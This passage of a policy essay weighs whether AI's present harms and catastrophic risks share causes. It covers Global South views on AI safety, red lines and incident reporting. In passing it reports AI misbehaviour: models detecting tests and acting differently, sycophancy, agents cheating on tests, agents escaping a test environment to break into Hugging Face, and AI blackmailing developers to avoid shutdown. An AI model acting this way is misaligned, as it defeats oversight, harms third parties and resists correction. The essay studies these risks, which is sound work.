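There is little evidence yet that AI's harms accumulate in this way. The Scientific Panel lists this as a gap because studies capture documented harms at one moment but "not the cumulative trajectory". Societies also adapt, as when banks that lose money to AI-assisted fraud improve their checks, which would raise the limit in the example again. Researchers would need to follow the same institutions for years to find out whether harms accumulate or fade.

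*Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Liu, Lauta and Maas, offers terms that fit both accounts. They think researchers have focused too narrowly on hazards, the events that do the damage, and should also study vulnerability and exposure. A virus is a hazard. People without immunity are vulnerable to it, and crowded housing exposes them. All three affect how many people die, and a government that can't prevent the virus can still reduce vulnerability and exposure.

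In these terms, an arms race makes a hazard more likely, while misinformation makes people more vulnerable. Accumulative risk is vulnerability that grows until ordinary hazards are enough to cause collapse. Singh and Vale's argument about the Global South also relies on unequal vulnerability. The Scientific Panel supports part of it, finding that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to AI's security risks because it relies on foreign software and has limited capacity to withstand or repair the damage. If harms from AI accumulate into a collapse, the first collapse might therefore happen in a poorer country. That would be a catastrophe for its people, but not an existential one in the standard sense unless it spread.

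### Four possible common causes

The careless-builder argument works only if some cause produces both present harms and catastrophic risks. Recurring candidates are concentrated power, competitive haste, opaque systems and weak accountability.

Concentrated power is the easiest common cause to measure. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and private companies produced 91% of notable models. A few firms therefore decide which languages their models learn well, which helps to explain why Tigrinya speakers get dangerous translations. Concentrated power could also lead to catastrophe if a government or company used the most powerful AI to make its own rule permanent. The Panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter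 media control. This suggests that states can already influence what models write, but it doesn't show that AI could make anyone's rule permanent. Overall, the evidence that power is concentrated is strong, the evidence that this contributes to present harm is reasonable, and the evidence that it could lead to catastrophe is weak.

Spreading power more widely also creates risks. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can do almost nothing to stop people from misusing the model. Concentrated power may therefore make one route to catastrophe more likely and another somewhat less likely.

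Competition plausibly led companies to rush out chatbots for companionship and emotional support before anyone knew how safe they were. The Scientific Panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots in this way, and that studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Plaintiffs allege in court that people died because some chatbots failed to respond properly to suicidal users. The same pressure could lead to catastrophe if a company or government, afraid of losing a race, skipped safety work on a system capable of escaping human control.

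The evidence that haste is a common cause is moderate. The Panel warns of a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries, and some AI executives have asked for a slower pace. But a company without rivals could also be careless, and competition does not always prevent caution. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a preview of its Mythos model, which had found serious security flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades.

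An AI system can be opaque because its owner won't explain it or because nobody can. Secrecy already does harm. The Scientific Panel says that many systems used to make decisions about people are not transparent enough for those people to get a proper remedy. A family that thinks software has set its health premium too high can't easily challenge the figure without knowing how it was calculated. Catastrophic risk depends more on the opacity that nobody can explain. Models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it, so a dangerous one might pass and later evade control. There is good evidence for both problems, but less that they are a single cause. If Kenya published the formula behind its health premiums, families could check their own, but publishing all of a leading model's parameters would not show whether it would behave dangerously outside tests.

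However, secrecy can make the second problem worse. Researchers are developing programs that examine a model's internal activity and predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can use these programs on a closed model only if the company gives them access to this activity.

Weak accountability helps to explain why Bismillah Bee, the widow in Telangana, waited more than seven years after software confused her husband with a car owner. It could also encourage companies to take very large risks. Suppose a company can earn $1 billion by releasing an AI agent early, and the release has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society, but a company that never has to pay for the damage would still profit from it.

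These figures are invented to illustrate a real incentive. The Scientific Panel says that assurance of AI safety still depends largely on the goodwill of developers. The evidence is therefore strong for present harms and reasonable for disasters that leave someone able to sue. It is weakest for extinction, because no court could make a company pay afterwards. Fear of liability would also restrain a company less if the possible damage far exceeded its assets.

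### What the Scientific Panel says about a link

The Scientific Panel's July 2026 report attributes the danger of catastrophic outcomes to a gap between rapidly improving AI and the methods for managing its risks. It does not claim that present harms lead to catastrophe. It comes closest to naming a common cause when it lists bias, deception, sycophancy and loss of control together as alignment problems, in which AI behaviour diverges from human goals and values.

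Sycophancy, or excessive flattery, appears to share a cause with some catastrophic risks. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a chatbot trained on their approval may flatter them instead of telling the truth. An agent that cheats on a test has similarly learned to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Bias fits less well because it often comes from skewed data, and grouping it with these problems does not show that they have the same cause.

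A better example is the Panel's finding that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English. Speakers of those languages therefore get worse protection from harmful content today. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could also try asking in one of those languages. The Panel documents this weakness in the safeguards but does not connect it to a catastrophe.

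The Panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers the break-in at Hugging Face. The Panel points out that one company's failure can harm other companies and countries, and that nobody working alone sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It does not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control.

Bengio saw three conditions for loss of control in the break-in: a misaligned goal, ability and opportunity. None of these is a prior injustice. The Panel adds in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. Haste or weak accountability could explain both that gap and the neglect of basic cybersecurity, but the Panel does not say in the press release why OpenAI overlooked basic precautions.

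In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) hold OpenAI responsible, arguing that the system did what the company had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They object that the Panel treats this mainly as a technical fault in the model, which shifts blame away from the people who built and deployed it. They also argue that existing principles of corporate liability are reason enough to act, without relying on disputed claims about extinction.

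The two explanations are more compatible than Tucker and colleagues suggest. A company can be negligent in giving an agent too much freedom, and the agent can also have learned a dangerous way of pursuing its goal. The Panel's brief, in a passage they quote, traces such behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues are right to warn against reading human motives into an agent's messages, but if an agent moves a bank's money, the bank loses the same amount whether or not the agent has a mind.

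Their argument also gives people who doubt that AI could cause extinction a reason to support stronger accountability. If the doubters are wrong, stronger accountability might reduce the risk of extinction too.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows when removing a common cause is better than fixing one problem further down the chain. All the figures are invented.

Suppose companies release AI systems without outside testing, and as a result a new welfare system has a 40% chance of containing a serious fault. An appeals office catches half of these faults before they harm anyone, so the chance of harm is 20%. There is also a 20% chance that some company releases a dangerous agent. Engineers fail to shut such an agent down 10% of the time, so the chance of a catastrophe is 2%.

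| Change | Chance that the welfare system harms people | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% × 50% = 20% | 20% × 10% = 2% |
| Outside testing halves unsafe releases | 20% × 50% = 10% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| The appeals office catches 75% of faults | 40% × 25% = 10% | 20% × 10% = 2% |
| Engineers fail to shut an agent down only 5% of the time | 40% × 50% = 20% | 20% × 5% = 1% |

Outside testing halves both risks because it acts on their common cause. A better appeals office helps only the people who depend on welfare, and a better shutdown procedure helps only against the dangerous agent. If all three cost the same, testing is the best use of the money.

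This result assumes that all the dangerous agents come from a cause that testing can address. Suppose four fifths of the catastrophic risk comes from agents that can recognise a test and pass it. Testing then halves only the remaining fifth, so the chance of a catastrophe falls by 10%, from 2% to 1.8%. The shutdown procedure works on both kinds of agent and still cuts the chance to 1%. People who cared mainly about catastrophe would then choose the shutdown procedure, while those who cared about welfare claimants would still choose testing or appeals.

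If a measure removes a fraction *r* of a cause, and a share *s* of some risk comes from that cause, the risk falls by *r* × *s*. In the second version, *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2 for catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe falls by 10%. People who think present harms and catastrophes are one problem in effect assume that *s* is large for both. Nobody knows the size of *s* for any of the four proposed causes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought adding numbers to their diagram would be valuable but challenging and speculative.

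### Where the link breaks

Some paths to catastrophe do not require any earlier injustice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one in which AI becomes better than people at most work, decision-making and companionship. Companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that replace them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. As companies grow richer, they gain influence over governments and culture, which makes the change harder to resist. People could permanently lose their influence over the world without any AI system revolting.

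Every step of this process could be legal, and many people might welcome the early ones. It could begin in a country with no surveillance cameras or biased welfare software, which counts against the idea that catastrophe grows out of the present harms that rights groups document. But because the process depends on competition, it supports the separate idea that competition could be a common cause of present harms and catastrophe.

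Many present harms have no convincing link to catastrophe. The Scientific Panel cites an estimate that people have made sexualised deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South. This is a terrible harm, but ending it would probably do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic or keep control of an advanced AI system.

A long chain of events could still link the deepfakes to a catastrophe, but such chains are usually weak. For example, the deepfakes might reduce trust in the police, which might weaken the government, which might then handle an epidemic badly. If a chain has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the last step happens only about 3% of the time.

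A link can also be real but too small to matter. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect AI to climate catastrophe partly through the energy used in training. They cite a figure of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for one language model, about as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. The world emits more than 35 billion tonnes a year, so one such model adds less than a hundred-millionth of the total. Companies now train much larger models, but the Scientific Panel says there is still no standard way to measure and report AI's environmental effects.

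The most serious objection is moral. If present harms matter only because they might lead to catastrophe, the people who suffer them become a means of protecting everyone else. Their claim to help would then depend on how much those harms contribute to catastrophic risk, and by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's causal diagram, several other groups would come before the targets of surveillance. The same reasoning could even be used to defend facial recognition, because helping police catch someone who was building a biological weapon might outweigh any number of wrongful arrests.

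Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe current AI's effect on existential risk as "over and above" the harm to people now, so both should count. But a funder or government may remember only the part about catastrophe. Human rights law gives a firmer basis for acting on present harms, because a state's duty to a widow it has wrongly denied food does not depend on whether her hunger might affect the rest of humanity.

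## Why do some researchers from the Global South want more attention to catastrophic risk?

Some researchers from the Global South, most of them African, draw a different conclusion from the inequalities the objectors describe. Like Singh and Vale, they think the same disaster would probably hurt a poor country more than a rich one. They argue that because poor countries also have little influence over the companies that might cause it, these countries have the most to lose by leaving catastrophic risk to others. Abungu, Malonza and Adan were already asking in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) whether such countries could help shape rules against AI catastrophes. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety.

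### Six reasons to worry about more capable AI

A year later, Abungu and four co-authors made the case in full in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024), published by a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. They define highly capable AI as systems that can do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people. They expected these systems in five to ten years, and thought they would pursue long-term goals with little or no human help. The definition doesn't say how many tasks a system must master, but in their economic argument they assume AI that can do every cognitive task a person can, which is a much higher bar.

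Like Singh and Vale, these researchers fear that poorer countries will lose the work that companies outsource to them for their low wages, along with the export income it brings. The possible loss varies by country. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsourced office work brings Ghana about $200 million, well under 1% of its economy. Kenya, where an industry association counts almost two million digital workers, may have more to lose.

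Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to make wars deadlier, through drone swarms and perhaps new biological weapons. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. Abungu and colleagues answer the objection that poor armies and rebel groups could not build advanced weapons by pointing out that foreign powers are already accused of sending drones to the war in Sudan. This is convincing for drones, but a group that wanted a biological weapon would still need a laboratory as well as instructions.

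They also fear that AI could make dictatorships more durable. Governments can use software to monitor critics around the clock, and armed machines would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Many Southern countries have weak courts and a history of repression. But Abungu and colleagues exaggerate when they call it "infinitely likely" that a long record of repression emboldens later rulers. By their own account, only four Latin American nations were free of dictatorship in 1977, and many developing countries have become more democratic since then.

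Some researchers also worry that AI could use detailed information about its users to manipulate them. Another concern is that models learn Western norms from their training data and from the people who rate their answers, and could spread those norms until other cultures decline or disappear.

The last reason is that loss of control might cause mass death, or even extinction. Abungu and colleagues find this especially unjust if the victims live in countries that gained little from the technology. That is a good reason for Southern governments to demand a say, but it doesn't show that loss of control threatens their citizens more than anyone else's. In a later paper, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Ireri, Abungu and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI would become misaligned in distinctively African ways. They expect African conditions to expose faults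 that exist everywhere. For example, a medical model that has only seen complete patient records might invent results when a power cut leaves half of them missing, which could also happen in a Norwegian hospital during a storm.

Of the risks on the list, only war and misalignment are clearly catastrophic. The others overlap with harms that rights groups already complain about, and the disagreement is mostly about timing. Abungu and colleagues think these harms will become much worse as AI improves, so they want governments to act before companies build more capable systems.

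They doubt that national rules will be enough, because people can get around website blocks, and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. They recommend that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, write its risks into policy and eventually law, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western countries. The coalitions would ask companies to pay special attention to effects on the South, a much vaguer request than one for a particular safety measure. They also want researchers and civil society to apply pressure. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, puts more emphasis on regional and national responses and considers global governance insufficient by itself.

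### Would a disaster hit poorer countries harder?

Attackers can use AI to search huge numbers of computers for weaknesses. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that automated attacks will exploit years of underinvestment in security. When a company fixes a flaw in its software, attackers can study the fix to identify the flaw. A hospital with technical staff might install the update that week, but others could remain exposed for years.

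Access to the best defensive tools is also unequal. Only about 50 industry partners received Anthropic's Mythos preview, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. They could use it to repair software the whole world relies on, but others benefit only once they install the repairs.

Segun and colleagues cite 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024. The figure is weak evidence of poor defences, because such counts usually include automated probes that never breach a system. The share of attacks that succeed would be better evidence.

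The evidence on health systems is stronger. Ireri and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the number the World Health Organization says universal health coverage requires. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. In an engineered pandemic, a clinic without power would struggle to keep vaccines cold or run oxygen equipment. Segun and colleagues add that false rumours led people to attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Factors other than poverty, such as age, would also matter. Covid mostly killed older people, which gave young populations some protection, but nobody can know whether an engineered virus would follow the same pattern.

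Africa also depends on foreign computers. It has about 2% of the world's data centres and less than 1% of its supercomputers, according to Segun and colleagues. If a clinic's diagnostic software runs on a server in Virginia, a cyberattack there could shut it down. Clinics that still work on paper would be largely unaffected, but there will be fewer of them as AI spreads. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

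### How large is a catastrophe?

Definitions of catastrophic risk written in rich countries can leave out disasters that would ruin a small country. OpenAI and Anthropic set the threshold for the worst harms at roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the death threshold but replace the dollar figure with 5% of a country's annual economic output.

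| Country | Annual output | 5% of output | $200 billion loss, in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.06 |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.5 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 243 |

Ireri and colleagues argue that Britain could borrow to recover from a $200 billion loss, whereas Kenya would exhaust its foreign reserves and probably need a bailout lasting decades. The comparison is a little unfair because a disaster in Kenya, which has less property to destroy, would rarely cost $200 billion.

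Suppose an AI-assisted attack on Kenya's banks cost $6.5 billion and killed nobody. It would be a national emergency, but a company using a $200 billion threshold would not count it as a catastrophe, because the loss would reach only about 3% of that figure. The 5% rule is hard to apply in very small economies. In São Tomé, a single large fraud could reach the rule's threshold of $41 million, and no laboratory can test a model against every possible fraud of that size.

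Ireri and colleagues also require the harm to be sudden and to depend on advanced AI, so a thousand deaths spread over ten years would not count. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues nearly the opposite, that ordinary failures can be existential for the people they hurt because the violence is slow. Its examples include credit software that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system with no appeals. The narrower definition is more useful to a team choosing which disasters to test for, but a health minister has no good reason to ignore slow deaths.

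### Little influence over developers and tests

Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models, according to Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says the next big advance in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. It suggests that middle powers could offer AI companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to the best systems. Some countries therefore have leverage, but using it this way may get them access without making the developer any more careful.

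Safety testing is another possible source of influence. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of government AI safety institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents in 2025, for which Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models, though it may have been able to. A team that only writes the questions cannot investigate a strange answer immediately and has to ask someone else to do it.

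Adan and colleagues found a similar division of labour in twelve African evaluation projects. Researchers who designed a test but didn't control the computers, money or access to models were at best partly independent. Adan and colleagues link this to a "paradox of participation", in which people from the South get a place in the process but no say over its resources or priorities. Their findings are good evidence for the representation claim.

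Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) argues that AI harms some people because they are left out of its design. Ireri and colleagues compare this to the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were weak and some areas needed long-term control of the disease instead. Similarly, an AI safety test that works well in London could miss problems in a rural clinic.

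### The network launched in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, research organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the founding partners as Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, and the International Innovation Corps. The network aims to study how AI performs in real use, develop oversight that suits local languages and institutions, and represent Southern concerns in international talks.

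Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, who later criticised the Global Dialogue, announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well AI works in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

None of these projects is about extinction or loss of control. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the launch that safety should also cover bias, misinformation and damage to water and the environment. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, where a pregnant woman whose waters have broken may use a phrase that translates literally as "I have thrown away water". A chatbot that misinterprets the phrase will not tell her to go to hospital.

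Such a mistake might hurt one woman, but many clinics could use the same software. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 clinics each receive ten urgent messages a month and the chatbot misses one in twenty. It would miss 6,000 emergencies a year. If enough of them ended in death or serious injury, the total could pass the threshold of thousands that Ireri and colleagues propose. Testing in local languages could therefore matter even to someone interested only in very large harms.

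Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) reports that the network asked the UN's Global Dialogue for local safety infrastructure, independent evaluation, a place for civil society, and attention to environmental harm and concentrated power. The network plans to publish a Global South AI Safety Report before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. So far, its work suggests that many Southern researchers would rather broaden the meaning of safety than give more attention to catastrophic risk.

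It is less clear who pays for the network. Aneja named partners at the launch but no funder. An official from the Indian government's AI programme promised "all necessary support", which may include money, and Microsoft offered investment in infrastructure. The Global Center on AI Governance lists Meta, Google and the Gates Foundation among its research partners, though they may not be funders.

### African groups that name extinction

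Other African researchers have been more direct about catastrophe. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, warn that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation, "or even human extinction", long before its promised benefits arrive. They recommend a permanent regional task force on AI safety, which could build on existing groups such as the ILINA Program, Action Lab Africa and the Wits MIND Institute. They also note that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu.

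Segun and colleagues include existential risk in their definition of AI safety but write mostly about elections, jobs, crime and the environment. Their plan puts protecting the human rights of the most vulnerable first. It also calls for an African AI Safety Institute, an annual African Union forum, public education, and a disinformation warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. They found evidence of work on AI safety or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, but the data end in 2023, so the number has probably grown.

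Abungu co-wrote five of the works discussed here, from 2023 to 2026, and several other authors appear more than once. The agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence of a broad Southern view than it would be if each had different authors.

### Northern money and scarce experts

Much of this research has ties to rich countries. Four of the five people who wrote the 2024 paper had positions at institutions in Britain, Canada or the United States, and Abungu was affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. British and Canadian aid money supported the report by Segun and colleagues, as well as one author's work on the paper by Ireri and colleagues. Iluobe and Selvan thank participants at a conference of the effective altruism movement.

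A critic could reasonably suspect that researchers choose topics their funders like, but this applies to both sides, since Northern donors also fund work on present harms. The researchers also do not simply repeat their funders' priorities. Segun and colleagues put human rights first, and Adan and colleagues, several of them at Oxford, criticise how Britain and others divide up safety testing.

Critics also object to the concepts used in AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Black racism in the AI safety literature, and concludes that the field does not intend to save everyone. Segun and colleagues are at least a partial exception, because they cite software that made errors on 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women. A gap in the literature is also poor evidence of what researchers intend, though it does support the narrower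 complaint that people who adopt the field's list of dangers may also overlook the dangers it omits.

The harder problem is how to use very few experts. *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, by the founder of AI Safety Nigeria, says that the people doing this work in Africa "can be counted on two hands", and that most of them do it alongside other jobs. That must be a narrow count, since Segun and colleagues alone number 25. Still, these experts have little time between them, and any they spend on loss of control leaves less for other work. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the New Delhi launch that several new safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

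In an earlier essay, *New Global Governance Window*, Wiaterek contrasted the North's talk of existential risk with the lack of electricity in much of sub-Saharan Africa. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has gone further, saying Africa should not even talk about AI until people have electricity. Iluobe and Selvan reply to the general idea that AI safety is a luxury. They say that the most important risks, such as disinformation and surveillance, are already present, and that the supposed trade-off between safety and development depends partly on politics and corporate influence.

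Their reply justifies spending on present harms, but it does little to show that a poor country should assign its few experts to loss of control. Sharing experts would help. If 40 countries jointly employed 20 specialists, each country would pay half of one specialist's salary.

### What do people in developing countries think?

Researchers do not speak for the public, and there seems to be little good evidence on which AI risks people in developing countries fear most. The surveys that Abungu and colleagues cite are mainly about trust. Ipsos found in 2022 that people in developing countries were more optimistic than people elsewhere about how AI would affect their lives. A 2023 study led by Nicole Gillespie found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in rich countries. In 2024, the Edelman Trust Institute reported a similar pattern for technology in general.

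Abungu and colleagues treat this trust as a weakness that manipulative AI could exploit, especially where fewer people can read. They put adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa at 66% in 2020, against a global average of 89%. But the link to AI manipulation is partly a guess based on studies of misinformation. Optimism may also be reasonable, since someone living a day's journey from a doctor could gain much more from a medical chatbot than someone living beside a hospital.

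We can't infer how people rank the risks of AI from how much they trust it. A farmer who likes an AI weather service may still fear AI weapons, and may fear losing her land even more. The experiments with headlines and campaign messages about extinction don't show how people in the Global South rank these risks, because they included only Americans and Britons. A better survey would ask people in their own languages how likely and how serious they think each danger is, and which one their government should spend money on first. Researchers would have to interview some people in person, because an online survey would miss those without internet access.

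## Which remedies serve both concerns, and where do they conflict?

A government can look for measures that reduce several of AI's dangers even if it can't rank those dangers. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for such measures on 7 September 2026, when he opened a session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva. He said that he, like some people in the industry, saw advanced AI as a possible "existential risk" to humanity (Türk, 2026, *HRC 63*). He also said that the freedom AI's owners talk about is little more than freedom to exploit people's data, and he asked governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

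### What Türk asked for

Most of the half-hour speech was about war, inequality and repression, so Türk's requests on AI were brief. He promised to write to AI companies and urge them to do what they could to reduce the risks. He wanted independent verification and more cooperation on security within the industry. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI or take part in its supply chains to agree on red lines. Taken literally, that group would include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose mines supply metals for electronics. Its foreign minister complained that month about receiving standards that others had written.

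A week later, Türk sent an open letter to countries and AI developers, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). His main requests, as reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), were for governments that host the leading AI companies to make those companies report serious incidents, to verify what their systems can do, and to require them to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways their work could violate people's rights, preventing those violations, and telling the public how. He called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", though he welcomed Dario Amodei's proposal for a slower pace. He also asked the United States and China to align their rules so that neither would relax them to get ahead.

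It is less clear what Türk meant by "existential", which he didn't explain in the speech. His spokeswoman told Farge, in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Humanity would normally survive such catastrophes. In the letter he wrote of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives", which is broader still. But his examples in the speech, AI that escapes its test environment and AI that blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, come from the debate about loss of control.

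Türk had previously emphasized other concerns. In November 2025 he called corporate influence a "clear and present" challenge, according to UN News' *UN rights chief* (2025). When Sharma (2026), in *UN rights chief*, asked him in February for the biggest human rights risks from AI's rapid growth, he named inequity, bias and discrimination. He did compare AI to Frankenstein's monster, a creation its maker no longer controls, but his example was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar. His office's June 2026 report centred on due diligence and the legal obligations of states, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Anadolu Agency's *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi* reports that as late as 7 July he was stressing mass surveillance, disinformation, bias and harm to children.

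The break-in at Hugging Face became public later that month. Türk's spokeswoman cited it, so it probably had more to do with the change than three years of speeches by AI executives. Türk also kept his older concerns. In November 2026 he complained that companies ran AI in a "medieval" way and that the underlying story was an old one about power, according to Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026). His speeches show that an official can take up the existential concern without dropping the others, though they can't show how his staff spend their time. Even in the letter, he wanted governments to judge AI primarily by its effect on human rights.

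### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly a year before Türk's speech. It calls on governments to agree on prohibitions, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. The campaign started with more than 200 prominent supporters and now lists over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. Fifteen of the supporters have won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, and 11 are former heads of state or ministers.

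The Global Call has a more mixed group of signatories than the 2023 extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety, which published that statement, signed the Call. So did Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the 2023 letter criticising the Bletchley Park summit for its focus on existential risk. Other signatories include the Manushya Foundation, Digital Futures Lab, and organisations from Nepal, Bangladesh and the Gambia. Among the individuals who signed are former UN human rights chief Mary Robinson, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and OpenAI's chief scientist.

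In the text they signed, engineered pandemics and "systematic human rights violations" appear in the same sentence, along with disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment. The examples of red lines are similarly mixed, and the organisers divide them into two kinds:

- **Uses** are things people may not do with AI. Examples are mass surveillance, social scoring, impersonating a human without saying so, and handing over the decision to launch nuclear weapons.
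- **Behaviours** are things an AI system may not do, whoever runs it. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* lists helping to create weapons of mass destruction and self-improvement without human authorisation. People would also have to be able to switch off any system at once if they lost control of it.

Most of the harms that rights groups document come from how people use AI. As the OECD explains, a system may be technically capable of surveillance, but nobody may deploy it for that. Loss of control concerns the system's own behaviour, as when agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects governments to enforce limits on use mainly by punishing people afterwards, and limits on behaviour partly through design requirements beforehand. A police chief who orders illegal surveillance can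 go on trial, but an agent can't, so someone has to build the limit into the system.

The Global Call is good evidence that people on both sides of the dispute can sign the same statement, but weaker evidence that they agree on policy, because the campaign endorses no particular red line. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights group, may have signed out of concern about surveillance, and PauseAI out of concern about extinction.

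Negotiation could also separate the two concerns again. The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator that states can agree on, since even rivals want to avoid a shared disaster. That reasoning works well for nuclear launches but badly for mass surveillance, which many governments practise and would like to continue. The organisers point out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, have already agreed to prohibit it. But that agreement is a recommendation, and Pakistan's interception system is one of several reasons to doubt that it restrains anyone. If diplomats keep only the prohibitions that every state can accept, they may keep the existential ones and drop those that rights groups care about most.

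They have little time to negotiate. Less than four months before the deadline, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported Türk's appeal to countries to agree on the lines in the first place.

### One reporting rule, two incidents

Incident reporting with independent verification is probably the best candidate for a shared remedy, because people on both sides ask for it. Türk wants it, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for a way to report incidents. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* asks for independent audits that bind companies and for incident-reporting rules that are more consistent across countries.

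Suppose a country passes one law requiring every organisation that runs an important AI system to keep records of what the system did, report serious incidents to a public authority, and let an independent verifier inspect the records. Welfare software then confuses a widow's late husband with a man who owned a car and cuts off her food ration, as happened to Bismillah Bee in Telangana. Separately, an AI agent leaves its test environment, finds a password and gets into another company's server.

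The table shows how the same law might treat them. The deadlines and numbers are invented.

| | The widow's ration | The escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices first | The widow | The company running the test, or its victim |
| What triggers a report | 100 wrong refusals, or 1% of refusals overturned | Any unauthorised access outside the test, even if harmless |
| Deadline | Ration restored within 2 days; report on the software within 30 | First warning within 24 hours; full report within 30 days |
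| What stays secret | Her personal details | The security flaw, until engineers fix it |
| What the verifier does | Rechecks a random sample of refusals | Searches all the records for similar behaviour |
| Remedy | Back payment, a corrected record, a search for others wrongly refused | A warning to everyone affected, compensation, a halt to the tests |

The widow knows that she has no food, but she doesn't know that software made the mistake or that thousands of others may have the same problem. The authority therefore needs a complaints office she can reach without a lawyer. In the other case, the company may be the only one that knows anything happened, so complaints are little use and the authority depends on compulsory reports, complete records and employees who can speak up without losing their jobs.

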